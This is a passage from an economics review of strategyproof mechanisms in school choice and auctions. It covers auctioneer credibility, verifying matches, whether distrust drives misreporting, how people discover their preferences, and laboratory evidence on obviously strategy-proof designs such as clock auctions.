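Gross and colleagues found that district leaders do use the lists for other purposes, such as deciding which popular schools to expand. Strategyproofness covers only the place a child receives, so a parent who wants her local school to survive has a reason to rank it higher than she otherwise would. The reason is weak, since one list among thousands will rarely affect such a decision. A bidder who deals with the same seller repeatedly has a stronger reason to misreport, because a seller who learns that the bidder would have paid 100 dollars can demand more next time. People who use recommender systems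 may have similar doubts about what happens to their feedback.

### What an auctioneer can get away with

In *Credible Mechanisms*, Akbarpour and Li (2018) consider an auctioneer who will cheat if nobody can notice. He announces the rules, then deals with each bidder separately, as if by telephone. A bidder knows what he has told her, whether she has won and what she must pay.

A bidder has an innocent explanation for what she sees in an auction if she would have seen exactly the same thing under the announced rules for some values the other bidders might have had. A departure from the rules is safe if it always leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if no safe departure would make the auctioneer better off than following the rules.

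The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Suppose Ana bids 100 dollars for an object worth 100 to her, and the highest rival bid is 60. She should pay 60, but the auctioneer has seen her bid, so he can invent a rival bid of 99 and charge her that. The price has an innocent explanation, since somebody else could have bid 99. The real rival loses either way, so he sees nothing unusual. The auctioneer gains 39 dollars, and the bidders can catch him only by telling each other what they bid.

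If Ana expects this, bidding honestly is no longer a dominant strategy. The table shows her profit in dollars from bidding 100 or 70.

| | Auctioneer follows the rules | Auctioneer invents a bid |
|---|---|---|
| Rival bids 60, Ana bids 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Rival bids 60, Ana bids 70 | 40 | 31 |
| Rival bids 80, Ana bids 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Rival bids 80, Ana bids 70 | 0 | 0 |

A bidder who thinks the auctioneer always cheats expects to pay, in effect, her own bid if she wins, so she would bid less than the item is worth to her. Distrust therefore can't explain the most common mistake in laboratory second-price auctions, which is to bid too much.

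Some auctioneers have behaved this way. Akbarpour and Li quote one in Connecticut who ran second-price auctions and admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next-highest bid was much lower. They also quote an industry newsletter's account of online advertising auctions in which the operators raised the minimum price after the bids had come in. The practice persisted because neither ad buyers nor publishers could see all the data.

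Akbarpour and Li then look for credible auctions among those that bring the seller the highest expected revenue. They assume that each bidder knows her own value, that values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which meets a technical condition called regularity, and that only the winner pays. Among auctions in which everyone submits one sealed bid, only the first-price auction with a suitable minimum price is credible. Strictly, this holds in the limit, as the possible values become very finely spaced. The winner pays what she bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing a rival, but bidders no longer have a dominant strategy.

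Under the same assumptions, the ascending auction with a suitable minimum price is the only one that is both credible and strategyproof. The auctioneer can still pretend that somebody else is bidding, but he doesn't know how high the last real bidder will go. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, so the best minimum price is 50. Ana's last rival drops out at 60. The auctioneer can sell to her now, or he can use fake bids to push the price to 70. He knows only that her value is between 60 and 100, so there is a one-in-four chance that she will quit before 70 and he will sell nothing. Fake bids would therefore earn him three quarters of 70 on average, or 52.50, which is less than the 60 he can get now. They also lower his expected revenue at every other price above the minimum.

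A seller in this setting can have any two of three things, but not all three: a single sealed round, a dominant strategy for bidders, and credibility. This helps explain why second-price auctions are rarer than their theoretical advantages suggest. The problem disappears if all bids are public, but bidders often want privacy. A mobile phone company, for example, may not want its rivals to learn how much it values a band of spectrum.

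Credibility addresses the fear that the operator will cheat, but participants may still doubt his claim that honesty is the best strategy. To address this doubt, Li recommends rules so simple that participants can see for themselves that honesty is best, even from a partial description.

### Checking a school match

School districts have no revenue to maximize, but they make mistakes and sometimes do favours. Möller mentions that Boston wrongly rejected dozens of students from its exam schools, an error that came to light in 2020 when a tutor noticed that a student's grades didn't match the official score. A similar error occurred in 2023, despite an external audit. In Chicago, an audit of admissions for 2016–17 found privileged treatment and extra screening of applicants.

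Möller adapts Akbarpour and Li's test to matching but makes no assumption about why an authority might depart from its rule. In his main model everyone knows the priorities and sees who got which place, while the lists stay private. He calls a rule transparent if at least one participant would detect any departure from it. He then proves that a strategyproof rule that is either stable or efficient is transparent only if it amounts to participants choosing in turn. (A rule is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.)

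A district that announces TTC can depart from it without students noticing. In Ana, Ben and Cy's district, Ana has top priority at Y but prefers X, and Cy has top priority at X but prefers Y, so TTC lets them swap. Suppose the district announces TTC but gives Ana her place at Y and Cy his at X. Ana may explain her assignment by supposing that Cy wanted X, and Cy may explain his by supposing that Ana wanted Y. Boston's officials raised a related objection when they chose DA in 2005, saying that the behind-the-scenes trading in TTC made assignments less transparent.

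DA does better on this point. Möller proves that a departure from DA escapes detection only if it always produces a stable match. Suppose a district skipped a child's first choice to fill an unpopular school, as some parents in Denver and New Orleans feared. Her first choice would then have an empty seat or a student with lower priority than hers. Her family could discover this if they knew her priority score and each school's capacity and cutoff (the lowest score it admitted).

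Stability alone doesn't make honesty safe, however. The old medical match was stable too. If an organiser announced the student-proposing version but secretly ran the hospital-proposing one, every student could find an innocent explanation for their result. In the example with two hospitals, Ana would get Y and assume that Cy had preferred X.

Participants can detect more departures from a rule by pooling what they know. Möller cites his work with Grigoryan, which shows that two people's information is enough to expose any departure from immediate acceptance, while exposing a departure from DA or TTC often takes everyone's. Immediate acceptance is therefore the easiest of the three to check, but like the first-price auction, it rewards misreports.

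In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan distinguish two things a student might want to check: whether the district computed her match correctly, which they call verifiability, and whether it used the promised procedure at all. A district can make matches verifiable by publishing cutoffs, or by having students apply to one school at a time and learn from the responses. If it does both, Hakimov explains, even a corrupt designer can't switch rules or give out false information without students noticing. Students don't need to see anyone else's list. Hakimov and Raghavan report strong support for these solutions in a laboratory experiment. But a student who could verify her match afterwards might still misreport her preferences if she doubts that honesty is safe even when the district follows the rule.

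### Does distrust cause misreports?

The medical students who ranked gift cards also answered yes-or-no questions about trust. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that 97.3% trusted the NRMP to run its algorithm honestly, so about 46 students did not. Even if all 46 had misreported in the gift-card task, they would have made up only about 12% of the misreporters. Distrust of the NRMP therefore can't explain most of the misreporting in this group.

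The study provides less information about how distrust affects the few students who feel it. Students who trusted the NRMP were 5 percentage points more likely to be honest, but so few distrusted it that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −8 to 18 points. The trust question was also about the NRMP, whereas the researchers ran the gift-card task.

Distrust of other participants was much more common. About 63% of the students didn't trust their fellow applicants to submit honest lists. As the theory predicts, they were just as honest in the task as the students who did. Students who trusted residency programmes to rank applicants fairly were 5 percentage points less likely to be honest than those who didn't. Perhaps students who expect programmes to judge purely on merit feel surer about which ones will reject them, but the study doesn't test this.

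Medical students may be unusually trusting, because they deal with a long-established national institution and many had received advice from their schools. The parents in New Orleans faced a new system and remembered principals picking their pupils, so distrust may well explain more of the misreporting there. To measure the effect of distrust, researchers would have to randomly vary how much reason people have to trust the operator and compare their lists. *Opaque Admissions*, an experiment registered to start in October 2026, comes close. Its organisers plan to study how people rank programmes when they have little information about how the lists are processed.

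## What if people do not yet know what they want?

A strategyproof rule rewards a student for reporting what she believes she wants, but her belief may be wrong. She may never have visited most of the schools on her form, and finding out which would suit her takes time and money.

Suppose school A is worth 6 to a student and is certain to admit her. School B is worth either 10 or 0 to her, with equal chance, depending on whether its teaching suits her. She can find out by spending a day there, but the visit lowers her payoff by 1. If she doesn't visit, B is worth 5 to her on average, so she would honestly rank A first.

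Let q be the chance that B would admit her. A visit changes her list only if B turns out to be worth 10, which happens half the time. She then ranks B first and is better off by 4 if B admits her. On average the visit gains her ½ × q × 4, or 2q, so it is worth the cost only if q is above one half.

| Chance that B would admit her | A first, without visiting | Visit B, then rank |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5.6 |
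| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 6 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 6 | 7 |

A student with a 30% chance should therefore rank A first without visiting B, even though she would have a 50% chance of preferring B if she knew more. Her list is not a misreport, because it matches her preferences when she submits it. But if a friend then told her all about B, a researcher who interviewed her a year later might well mistake the list for a misreport. A student with the same tastes and an 80% chance would visit B, and half the time she would then rank it first. Anyone comparing the two students' opposite lists would attribute the difference to their tastes rather than their chances.

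Uncertainty about what they want may explain why so many applicants choose the same famous schools. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) quotes the journalist and Duke professor Frank Bruni on students who "couldn't really tell me why they wanted Duke". It also cites Narita's study of New York City, where many students revised their choices after learning more about the schools. Their new choices depended more on personal circumstances such as distance and language. This uncertainty cannot explain the scholarship mistakes in Israel and Hungary, however, because applicants don't need to visit a university to know that free tuition is better.

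### Paying to find out

Immediate acceptance gives a student more to investigate than DA does. To decide whether to risk ranking B first, she needs to know how much better B is than A and how many other people want B. Under DA, she only needs to know which of the two she prefers. Chen and He tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. As Artemov and Pan summarize, participants were willing to pay significantly more for information under immediate acceptance than under DA, and overall they tended to buy too much. So a strategyproof rule spares families some research into their rivals, though they still have to research the schools.

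Participants in Artemov and Pan's experiment bought too little information. The 180 participants, at the University of Melbourne, played in groups of three. School A had one seat and paid 30 Australian dollars. School B had room for everyone and paid either 40 or 10 dollars with equal chance, drawn separately for each person. Participants first decided whether to pay to learn what B was worth to them, then took turns picking a school in random order. Unlike in the example above, everybody knew the value of the school that was hard to get into.

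Whoever picks first gains 5 dollars on average from learning B's value, because half the time she finds that B is worth 40 dollars to her and takes it instead of A, which is worth 30. Someone with an even chance of finding A still free gains 2.50 dollars on average, because if A is taken, she gets B whatever she knows. Learning also helps others, because a first picker who discovers that B suits her leaves A for the next person. She has no reason to count that benefit when she decides whether to pay to learn B's value, so too few people may do so.

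In theory, a district can sometimes correct this by telling people less about their place in the order. Suppose learning what you want costs 3 dollars. If everyone knows their exact place, only the first picker pays, since the second gains at most 2.50 dollars. If the first two pickers know only that they are in the top two, each expects to gain 3.75 dollars if the other also learns, so both pay.

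In the laboratory, by contrast, participants earned the most when they knew their exact place, less when they knew it roughly, and the least when they knew nothing about it. Those who knew nothing had trouble working out how other people's decisions affected their own chances. When more of the others learned B's value, A was more likely to be free, so these participants should have offered more for the information, but 19% did so and 22% offered less. Full disclosure was simpler, and this outweighed the theoretical advantage of disclosing less.

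It didn't eliminate mistakes, however. Some participants still offered the wrong amount when the experimenters told them their exact chance of getting into A, and about 17% would pay for the information when that chance was zero. But participants used what they learned well. They made 27 wrong choices of school, and the participant had paid to learn B's value in only one of them.

Practice may explain why Artemov and Pan's participants bought too little information while Chen and He's bought too much. Artemov and Pan gave theirs 15 practice rounds, in which they bought too much at first and then gradually bought less. Real applicants rarely get to practise, so Chen and He's result may be the better guide to what they do. But Artemov and Pan also cite two studies in which people bought too much information when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap. This would happen if people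 took too little notice of the price, in which case neither overspending nor underspending would be the general rule.

### Waiting for an offer

A student could avoid wasted visits if she knew who would admit her before visiting. With a 30% chance at B, she loses 0.4 on average by visiting now. If she first learned B's answer, she would visit only if it was yes, and each visit would gain her 2, less the 1 she gives up to make it. Knowing the answer first is worth 0.3 to her on average.

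Immorlica and co-authors made this argument in general form in 2020. According to Artemov and Pan, they show that students benefit from learning which universities are open to them before they research any, but that waiting to find out can lead to a deadlock. Whether B has room for one student may depend on what the others choose, and the others may be putting off their own research for the same reason. A district can help by publishing information it already has. New York City began showing families their lottery numbers in 2022, and one argument for doing so was that it would help them plan their school search.

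Germany's national clearinghouse for university admissions runs the first stages of DA in real time, so a student can hold several offers while she makes up her mind, and they don't expire in the meantime. Grenet, He and Kübler (2022), in *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*, found that students accept early offers more often than later ones, although the early offers are no more desirable. According to ANR's *FRAL*, a summary by a French funder of the research, the timing of an offer was unrelated to how the student had initially ranked the programmes or how selective they were. The comparison covers only programmes that the student could have attended in the end, and the effect was larger the earlier the offer came.

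The example with A and B predicts this pattern. An offer from B raises q to 1, so the student visits B, and half the time she likes it enough to choose it. If the offer arrives after she has finished her research, she may never look at B closely. A student who knew her preferences from the start would have no reason to care when the offer arrived.

Grenet and colleagues also have survey evidence that students discover their preferences during the admissions process. But early offers might influence students for other reasons. A student who has held a place for a while may have begun to picture herself there and be reluctant to give it up, much as in the theory of expectations-based loss aversion. Or she may be flattered that the programme chose her so soon. Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, reproduced the main results from the original data,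 which makes a computing error unlikely but doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

If students are still discovering their preferences when offers arrive one at a time, the outcome depends partly on luck, because students look more closely at a programme if its offer comes first. Grenet and colleagues propose sending early offers in a batch, so that students know what is available before they start researching programmes.

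In graduate admissions, students often learn the most about programmes on visit days, which come after the offers. *Matching Under Preference Uncertainty* (2025), a theoretical paper, models such a market, in which institutions choose how many offers to send so that they expect to fill their places exactly. In this model, an applicant who receives strictly more information can end up worse off. One likely reason is that institutions change their cutoffs when applicants become more or less likely to accept.

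### Putting a number on a course

People who do know what they like may still have trouble expressing it on a form. Experiments with induced preferences can't reveal much about this, because the experimenter assigns participants their preferences and then asks them to report those preferences. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, studied real preferences. In 2011 they asked 132 MBA students at the Wharton School to build schedules from 25 courses planned for the next term.

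At the time, Wharton allocated courses through an auction with artificial money, and it was considering a new rule in which each student gets a nearly equal budget and reports her preferences. A computer then finds prices at which the courses roughly fill up, and buys each student the schedule she likes best within her budget. The rule is only approximately strategyproof, but Budish and Kessler told the students to report truthfully, so most of the errors they found were probably not attempts to game the rule.

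A term at Wharton can allow hundreds of millions of schedules, too many for a student to rank. So students gave each course up to 100 points, and they could add or subtract points for pairs of courses that went well or badly together. The computer ranked schedules by their total points. To check these rankings, Budish and Kessler showed each student up to 19 pairs of schedules and asked which schedule in each pair she preferred.

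The students' direct choices agreed with the computed ranking 84% of the time, and 92% when they said they strongly preferred one schedule. Three quarters of the students contradicted their reports at least once, but large contradictions were rare.

Students found it easier to rank courses than to say how much they liked each one. Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses, and another contains her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. Her ranking alone shows that the first schedule is better. But if one schedule contains her top two courses and her eighth, ninth and tenth, and the other contains her third to seventh, the answer depends on how many points she gave each course. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common when the answer depended on the points. This favours DA, which asks only for a ranking.

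The inaccurate reports made the new rule less useful. The table shows, by two measures, how many students did better under each rule. The other students got the same schedule under both rules or had no consistent preference.

| | New rule better | Auction better |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by students' reports | 79 | 35 |
| Judged by their direct choices | 56 | 42 |

Based on the preferences students reported, the new rule had a large lead, but the lead was much smaller when students looked at the actual schedules. That lead, 56 to 42, could easily be chance, though fewer students envied a classmate's schedule under the new rule, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Students also had only ten minutes to fill in the form and nothing at stake, so they might report more accurately in real life. Wharton adopted the rule in 2013. The share of students who called the course allocation system effective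 or very effective rose from 24% in the last year of the auction to 53% in the first year of the new rule.

### Is there a true preference to report?

Budish and Kessler treat the students' direct choices as their true preferences, but these choices weren't entirely consistent either. The two rules gave 115 students different schedules. Budish and Kessler asked these students to compare their two schedules at the start of the questions and again at the end, with left and right swapped, and 17 changed their answer. Some of the 17 were probably indifferent, which the form didn't let them say. If the two answers were equally prone to independent errors, each was wrong about 8% of the time. Errors at that rate in all the direct choices would account for roughly half of the contradictions that Budish and Kessler attribute to the reports.

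The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and construct one while they answer. For example, if one bet offers a good chance of a small prize and another a small chance of a large prize, many people would rather play the safer bet but demand a higher price to sell the riskier one. Rees-Jones and Shorrer list "incompletely constructed preferences" among the possible explanations for misreporting.

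If Slovic is right, "true preference" is not always well defined. But the definition of a strategyproof rule assumes that a participant already has preferences P when she picks up the form. Suppose she would put A first if asked to rank schools, but B first if asked to give each school a mark out of 100. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest list is a dominant strategy whichever school she prefers, but this doesn't determine which one she prefers.

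The example at the start of this section assumes that the student has a preference to discover, since B is worth either 10 or 0 to them before they visit. The German evidence fits this assumption, but it would also fit if an early offer created the student's liking for a programme. In that case, whoever schedules the offers would partly decide what students want, rather than using better timing to help them find programmes that already suit them.

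At Wharton, the two ways of asking usually gave the same answer when students felt strongly, which suggests that they had real preferences about large differences. The answers differed more often when the choice was close, but then a student loses little by her own standards whichever answer she gives. The problem is more serious when a family knows little about a choice that matters a great deal, such as which school a child will attend for the next seven years. The family's honest list may depend on which school it visited first, and a strategyproof rule will use that list as given.

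## What makes an honest strategy obviously best?

Bidders who overbid in sealed-bid second-price auctions do much better when the price rises on a clock and they only have to decide when to drop out. Li gives figures from a 1987 experiment by Kagel and colleagues, in which each person played 30 rounds. The final price exactly matched the price under honest bidding in 76% of the clock auctions, but in at most 20% of the sealed-bid ones. Both auctions are strategyproof, and in theory they are equivalent, because choosing a bid is like choosing when to drop out. So something other than strategyproofness must make the honest strategy easier to find in the clock auction.

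Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard that the clock auction meets and the sealed-bid auction doesn't. Write S for a participant's honest strategy, S′ for any other strategy, and Q for everything that the other participants and chance might do. Ordinary dominance requires that u(S, Q) ≥ u(S′, Q) for every Q, with the same Q on both sides, so she has to compare the two strategies case by case. S is obviously dominant if, at every point where S and S′ first call for different choices,

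u(S, Q) ≥ u(S′, Q′) for every Q and every Q′ that could have led to that point.

Here Q and Q′ can differ, so the worst outcome still possible under S must be at least as good as the best outcome still possible under S′. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof (OSP) if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her preferences.

Li tests the definition on a bidder who values an object at 10 dollars.

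| Her choice | Worst result of honesty | Best result of deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Clock at $7: stay in until $10, or quit now | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at $11: quit now, or stay in | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed bid: $10, or $11 | 0 | nearly 10 |

When the clock is at 7 dollars, quitting gets her nothing, and staying in until 10 can't lose her money. When the clock is at 11, winning would lose her money. The sealed-bid auction fails the test because a bid of 11 might win at a price close to zero, while a bid of 10 might lose.

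The comparison starts only where the two plans first call for different choices. Suppose a bidder on the clock honestly plans to drop out at 10 dollars but considers staying in until 14. Under both plans, she stays in at every price below 10. By the time the plans differ, she can no longer win at 2, which would have beaten the worst result of the honest plan. In a sealed-bid auction, she has to choose between bidding 10 and 14 while every price is still possible.

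The same contrast exists in serial dictatorship. If participants pick in turn, each gets whatever she picks, so taking the best remaining prize is obviously dominant. If they submit lists in advance, honesty is not obviously dominant, because an honest list might get someone her third choice, while a list with her top two prizes swapped might yield her second choice.

### What a person can recognize

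Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person can recognize as dominant without contingent reasoning. To illustrate, a player chooses Left or Right without seeing whether another player has chosen Up or Down. She knows that Left can lead to 40 or 20 dollars and Right to 30 or 10, but not which prize goes with Up and which with Down. At least two games fit what she knows.

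| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other player chose Up | 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Other player chose Down | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Left is dominant in the first game but not in the second, and she can't tell which one she is playing. According to Li's theorem, a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if it is dominant in every game that looks the same to the participant in this sense.

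The theorem suggests one reason why people overbid. A third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid, looks the same to this kind of bidder as a second-price auction. In both, the winner pays no more than her bid and the losers pay nothing. Suppose she values the object at 10 dollars and her rivals bid 12 and 4. In a third-price auction, she could bid 13, win, and pay only 4. So overbidding may be a good strategy in an auction she could confuse with the second-price auction. Confusing one clock auction with another that looks the same would do no harm, because the honest strategy is dominant in both.

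Participants can therefore also see that honesty is best from a partial description of the rules. Li's example is an auction that the US Federal Communications Commission ran in 2017 to buy back broadcast rights from television stations. The commission made each station an offer that could only fall from round to round, and a station could quit at any time and stay on the air. To decide when to lower an offer, the commission had to check which stations could share channels without interfering with each other, which involved up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million potential conflicts. Most stations had no way to check these calculations. But a station that would sell for no less than $5 million only had to know that it should quit once the offer fell below that amount.

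### What an operator can promise

Li's other main theorem is about trust. Suppose the operator of a mechanism deals with each participant privately and can only make her promises that she could catch him breaking. Li proves that honesty remains a dominant strategy under such promises if and only if the rule has an OSP version.

Akbarpour and Li showed that if the operator of a sealed-bid second-price auction can invent rival bids, a bidder has reason to bid less than her value. In a clock auction, fake bids may still cost her money, but her best strategy is still to stay in until the price reaches her value. Akbarpour and Li's test of credibility is whether the operator would gain by cheating, whereas OSP ensures that honesty remains the bidder's best strategy even if he cheats in ways she can't detect.

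### Three pairs of games

In 2015 Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four. He compared three pairs of games. The two games in each pair produce the same results if everybody plays the dominant strategy, but only one of them is obviously strategy-proof (OSP).

The first pair was the sealed-bid second-price auction and the clock auction, for prizes worth between 10 and 130 dollars. Some students might have done better with a clock just because they had seen auctions like it, so Li added a second pair that nobody would have seen before. In these auctions, the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount between 0 and 3 dollars, and she paid that amount on top of the second-highest bid. The last pair was two versions of serial dictatorship with four cash prizes of up to 1.25 dollars. In one, students submitted ranked lists, and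 in the other, they picked in turn.

Each group played ten rounds of an ordinary auction, ten of the corresponding unfamiliar one, and ten of serial dictatorship. The instructions didn't mention dominant strategies. For the auctions, the table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For serial dictatorship, it shows the share of games in which somebody got a different prize than they would have under honest play.

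| | Rounds | Not OSP | OSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship | 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| | 6–10 | 29% | 7% |

These errors are large compared with the roughly 4 dollars that the winner of an ordinary auction would make on average if everyone bid honestly. Errors were smaller in the OSP version of every pair, in both early and late rounds. Generosity or spite can't easily explain all three results, because bids in an auction affect the group's total earnings, while the four prizes in serial dictatorship always add up to the same amount.

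Even when students picked in turn and only had to take the largest sum on the screen, about 7% of games contained an error. Some of the students who erred may have been careless, or may have left the larger sum for someone else out of kindness. A similar number of the errors under ranked lists probably had nothing to do with strategy either.

### Which part of the clock helps?

A clock auction differs from a sealed-bid auction in several ways, and Li's experiment changed them all at once. His clock bidders decided one price at a time, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof (OSP). But they also watched the price rise on a screen and saw how many rivals were still in.

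Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these changes in an experiment published in 2022, which Zhang reviews, by repeating Li's auctions and adding intermediate versions. In one, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock rise until it reached their bid or the auction ended. They couldn't do anything while the clock ran, so this was still a sealed-bid auction and not OSP. In another, people bid live on the clock but couldn't see when their rivals dropped out.

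| Change | Makes the auction OSP? | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show bidders a clock after they submit sealed bids | No | About half |
| Let them bid live on the clock | Yes | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Also show them when rivals drop out | It already is | Almost 40% |

If obvious dominance were the whole explanation, only the middle change would matter. Seeing rivals leave shouldn't matter, because a bidder who knows what the object is worth to her should stop at the same price however many rivals remain. But most of the advantage that Li measured seems to come from what bidders saw, which OSP doesn't predict. Live bidding may still have an effect, since the best estimate is still 12%.

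Li mentions the experiment and asks why showing people a clock makes the dominant strategy easier to see. Bidders may learn from watching what happens to their own bids. The passive clock's effect appeared about one round later than the live clock's, as one would expect if bidders had to see the clock run before it could help them. This matters in school admissions and other settings where people take part only once, because a passive clock can help them only if they get a practice run, whereas a live clock guides them through the decision itself.

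An experiment on serial dictatorship suggests that OSP matters more, at least in how people play. Zhang describes a procedure by Bó and Hakimov in which everyone tentatively picks a prize, and anyone whose pick goes to a person with higher priority picks again from a smaller menu. The procedure isn't OSP, because a participant can lose her pick. Under ranked lists, 72% of play was honest, compared with 75% under this procedure, which is not a significant difference. When people picked in turn and kept their picks, 98% of play was honest.

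That change made people much more honest, but their prizes were no better than under tentative picking, so most of the mistakes it removed must have been harmless. Tentative picking had got people better prizes than ranked lists, even though it hardly changed how often they were honest. A designer who cares about which prizes people get might be satisfied with tentative picking, but one who wants to infer people's preferences from their choices would have reason to insist on OSP.

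### When each step is easy but there are many

An OSP mechanism can still be hard to play for reasons unrelated to other people's hidden choices. Nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess, but suppose it can. A winning strategy is then obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no deviation can do better. But no human could find it. The definition assumes that a player can plan all her own later moves and carry out the plan.

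Pycia and Troyan therefore proposed a strong version of OSP, which drops this assumption. As Zhang sets out the definition, the worst result that could follow the right choice, whatever the participant and everybody else do next, must be at least as good as the best result that could follow any other choice. Picking in turn passes this test because each person chooses only once. A winning first move in chess fails because White can still lose by playing badly later.

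The clock auction fails too. If the bidder who values the item at 10 dollars stays in at 7, she might forget to stop and end up paying 14. Pycia and Troyan also define intermediate standards, which depend on how many of their own moves participants have to plan. In a clock auction, the bidder only has to plan one step ahead. Staying in at 7 is safe as long as she trusts herself to quit at the next price if she wants to.

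Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested a rule that meets this one-step standard. Two people divide 20 units, such as hours of tutoring. Each has an ideal amount and loses a point for every unit above or below it. The rule, which economists call the uniform rule, gives each person 10 if both want at least 10 or both want at most 10. Otherwise, if they want more than 20 in total, the person who wants less gets her ideal amount, and if they want less than 20, the person who wants more gets hers. The other person gets the rest. If their ideals are 17 and 5, the total is 22, so the one who wants 5 gets it and the other gets 15. If their ideals are 3 and 13, the total is 16, so the one who wants 13 gets it and the other has to take 7.

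In the direct version, both report their ideal amounts at the same time, and honesty is a dominant strategy. In the OSP version, both start with 10 units, and each says whether she would like one unit more, one unit less or no change. If one wants more and the other wants less, the split shifts one unit at a time until either stops it. Each can safely continue towards her ideal, because at worst the other person stops and she keeps what she has.

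In the experiment, 160 students at Texas A&M University each used one of four versions for 12 rounds. The direct version produced the right split about half the time, and the OSP version did no better. A third version, in which the second person saw the first person's report before making her own, did slightly better. The fourth did best by a wide margin. It was the direct version, except that people could see each other's tentative reports and the resulting split while they were deciding.

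Individual choices were consistent with a dominant strategy more often in the OSP version than in any other. But people had to make several choices in a row, and one mistake could end the game too early. Two players with ideals of 17 and 5 have to make 11 correct decisions between them to reach the right split. If each decision independently had a 95% chance of being correct, they would reach that split in only 57% of games.

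In the direct version, by contrast, many mistakes don't change the outcome. If the modest person reports 5, the other gets 15 whether she reports 15, 17 or 20. Brown and colleagues found that people often reached the right split through reports that were not dominant strategies. This was easier than usual because the experimenters told everyone the other person's ideal amount. The OSP sessions also took place in 2021, almost four years after the others, so differences between the groups of students may have affected the comparison. Even so, the experiment shows a real drawback of splitting one decision into many.

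### An easy game that fails the test

Chess is hard but passes Li's test, and Zhang gives an example of an easy game that fails it. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Whatever the other player picks, a player earns one more point by raising her own number by one, so both should pick 10.

Picking 10 isn't obviously dominant, even though the choice seems easy. Picking 10 earns 10 points if the other player picks 0, while picking 3 earns 203 if the other player picks 10. Zhang proves that no strategyproof game with these outcomes is OSP, so a designer can't fix this by having the players move in steps. Picking 10 fails the test because the test compares total payoffs, which depend heavily on the other player's number. But a person comparing 10 with 9 can ignore that number, because it adds the same amount either way.

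Zhang therefore proposes a different test, which compares neighbouring strategies. A game passes if a player who keeps switching to a better neighbour always ends up at a dominant strategy. The number game passes because each step up earns another point. Chess fails because a player may have to correct two mistakes at once to see an improvement. Suppose that White's plan contains two blunders, and that the second comes up only if she avoids the first. If she corrects only the first, she reaches the position where she makes the second, so the change doesn't reliably help. Correcting only the second changes nothing, because she never reaches that position.

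The number game is less persuasive as evidence about people. Zhang says it seems easy but reports no experiment on it. Even if people did pick 10, they might do so without comparing neighbours, because a high number is also by far the kindest choice.

His test alone can't explain why clocks help, because the sealed-bid auction passes it too. So do DA and TTC, provided that every swap of two adjacent schools on a list could matter in some case. Zhang's explanation is that a clock prompts people to make the useful comparison. At a price of 7 dollars, a bidder in effect considers whether she prefers a bid of 7 or 8. The passive clock fits this account, since it runs through the same prices after she has bid.

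Zhang doesn't formally define a prompt, which makes the account harder to test. He acknowledges that it doesn't explain why seeing rivals drop out helps, or why people in sealed-bid auctions bid too much rather than too little. The passive clock also gives people feedback on their own bids, so simple learning could explain the results equally well. He plans an experiment with a multi-unit auction in which bidders answer a separate question about each unit. If they do better than bidders who state a total at each price, OSP couldn't be the reason, because neither version is OSP.

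### Where no such rule exists

OSP rules are also rare. Li proves that when each participant either gets one thing or doesn't, and money can change hands, every OSP rule is essentially some kind of clock auction. Each person chooses between a sure result, such as leaving with nothing, and an alternative whose price keeps getting worse for her. The best-known clock auction for identical units is not OSP when bidders want several units, because a bidder who gives up one unit early may still win the others cheaply, which beats the worst result of honest bidding.

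Matching is harder still, because there is usually no price to adjust. Li shows this for TTC with an example that fits three students trading dormitory rooms. Ana, Ben and Cy each have one room and like it least of the three. Ana prefers Ben's room to Cy's. Someone has to be the first to reveal which of the other two rooms they prefer, so suppose it is Ana.

If she honestly names Ben's room, Ben and Cy may want each other's rooms and swap, leaving her with her own, which is her last choice. If she names Cy's room instead and Cy wants hers, she and Cy swap and she gets her second choice. The best result of misreporting is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty isn't obviously dominant for her. The same argument applies to Ben and Cy, so nobody can go first. Li concludes that TTC has no OSP version when three or more people can have any preferences over the rooms.

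There are exceptions. If every school ranks students in the same order, as when a single exam decides priority, DA and TTC both reduce to serial dictatorship, which is OSP if students pick in turn. Zhang notes that TTC also has an OSP version when priorities are "acyclic", which rules out conflicts like the one over the three rooms. But such conflicts are hard to avoid when each school favors children who live nearby, because different children then have priority at different schools.

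Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that no OSP mechanism always produces a stable match when schools can have any priorities, so DA has no OSP version in general. Later papers by Thomas and by Troyan identify the special cases in which OSP is possible for DA and TTC. A district that wants stable matches and lets its schools rank students differently usually can't use an OSP mechanism.

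## Does asking one question at a time help?

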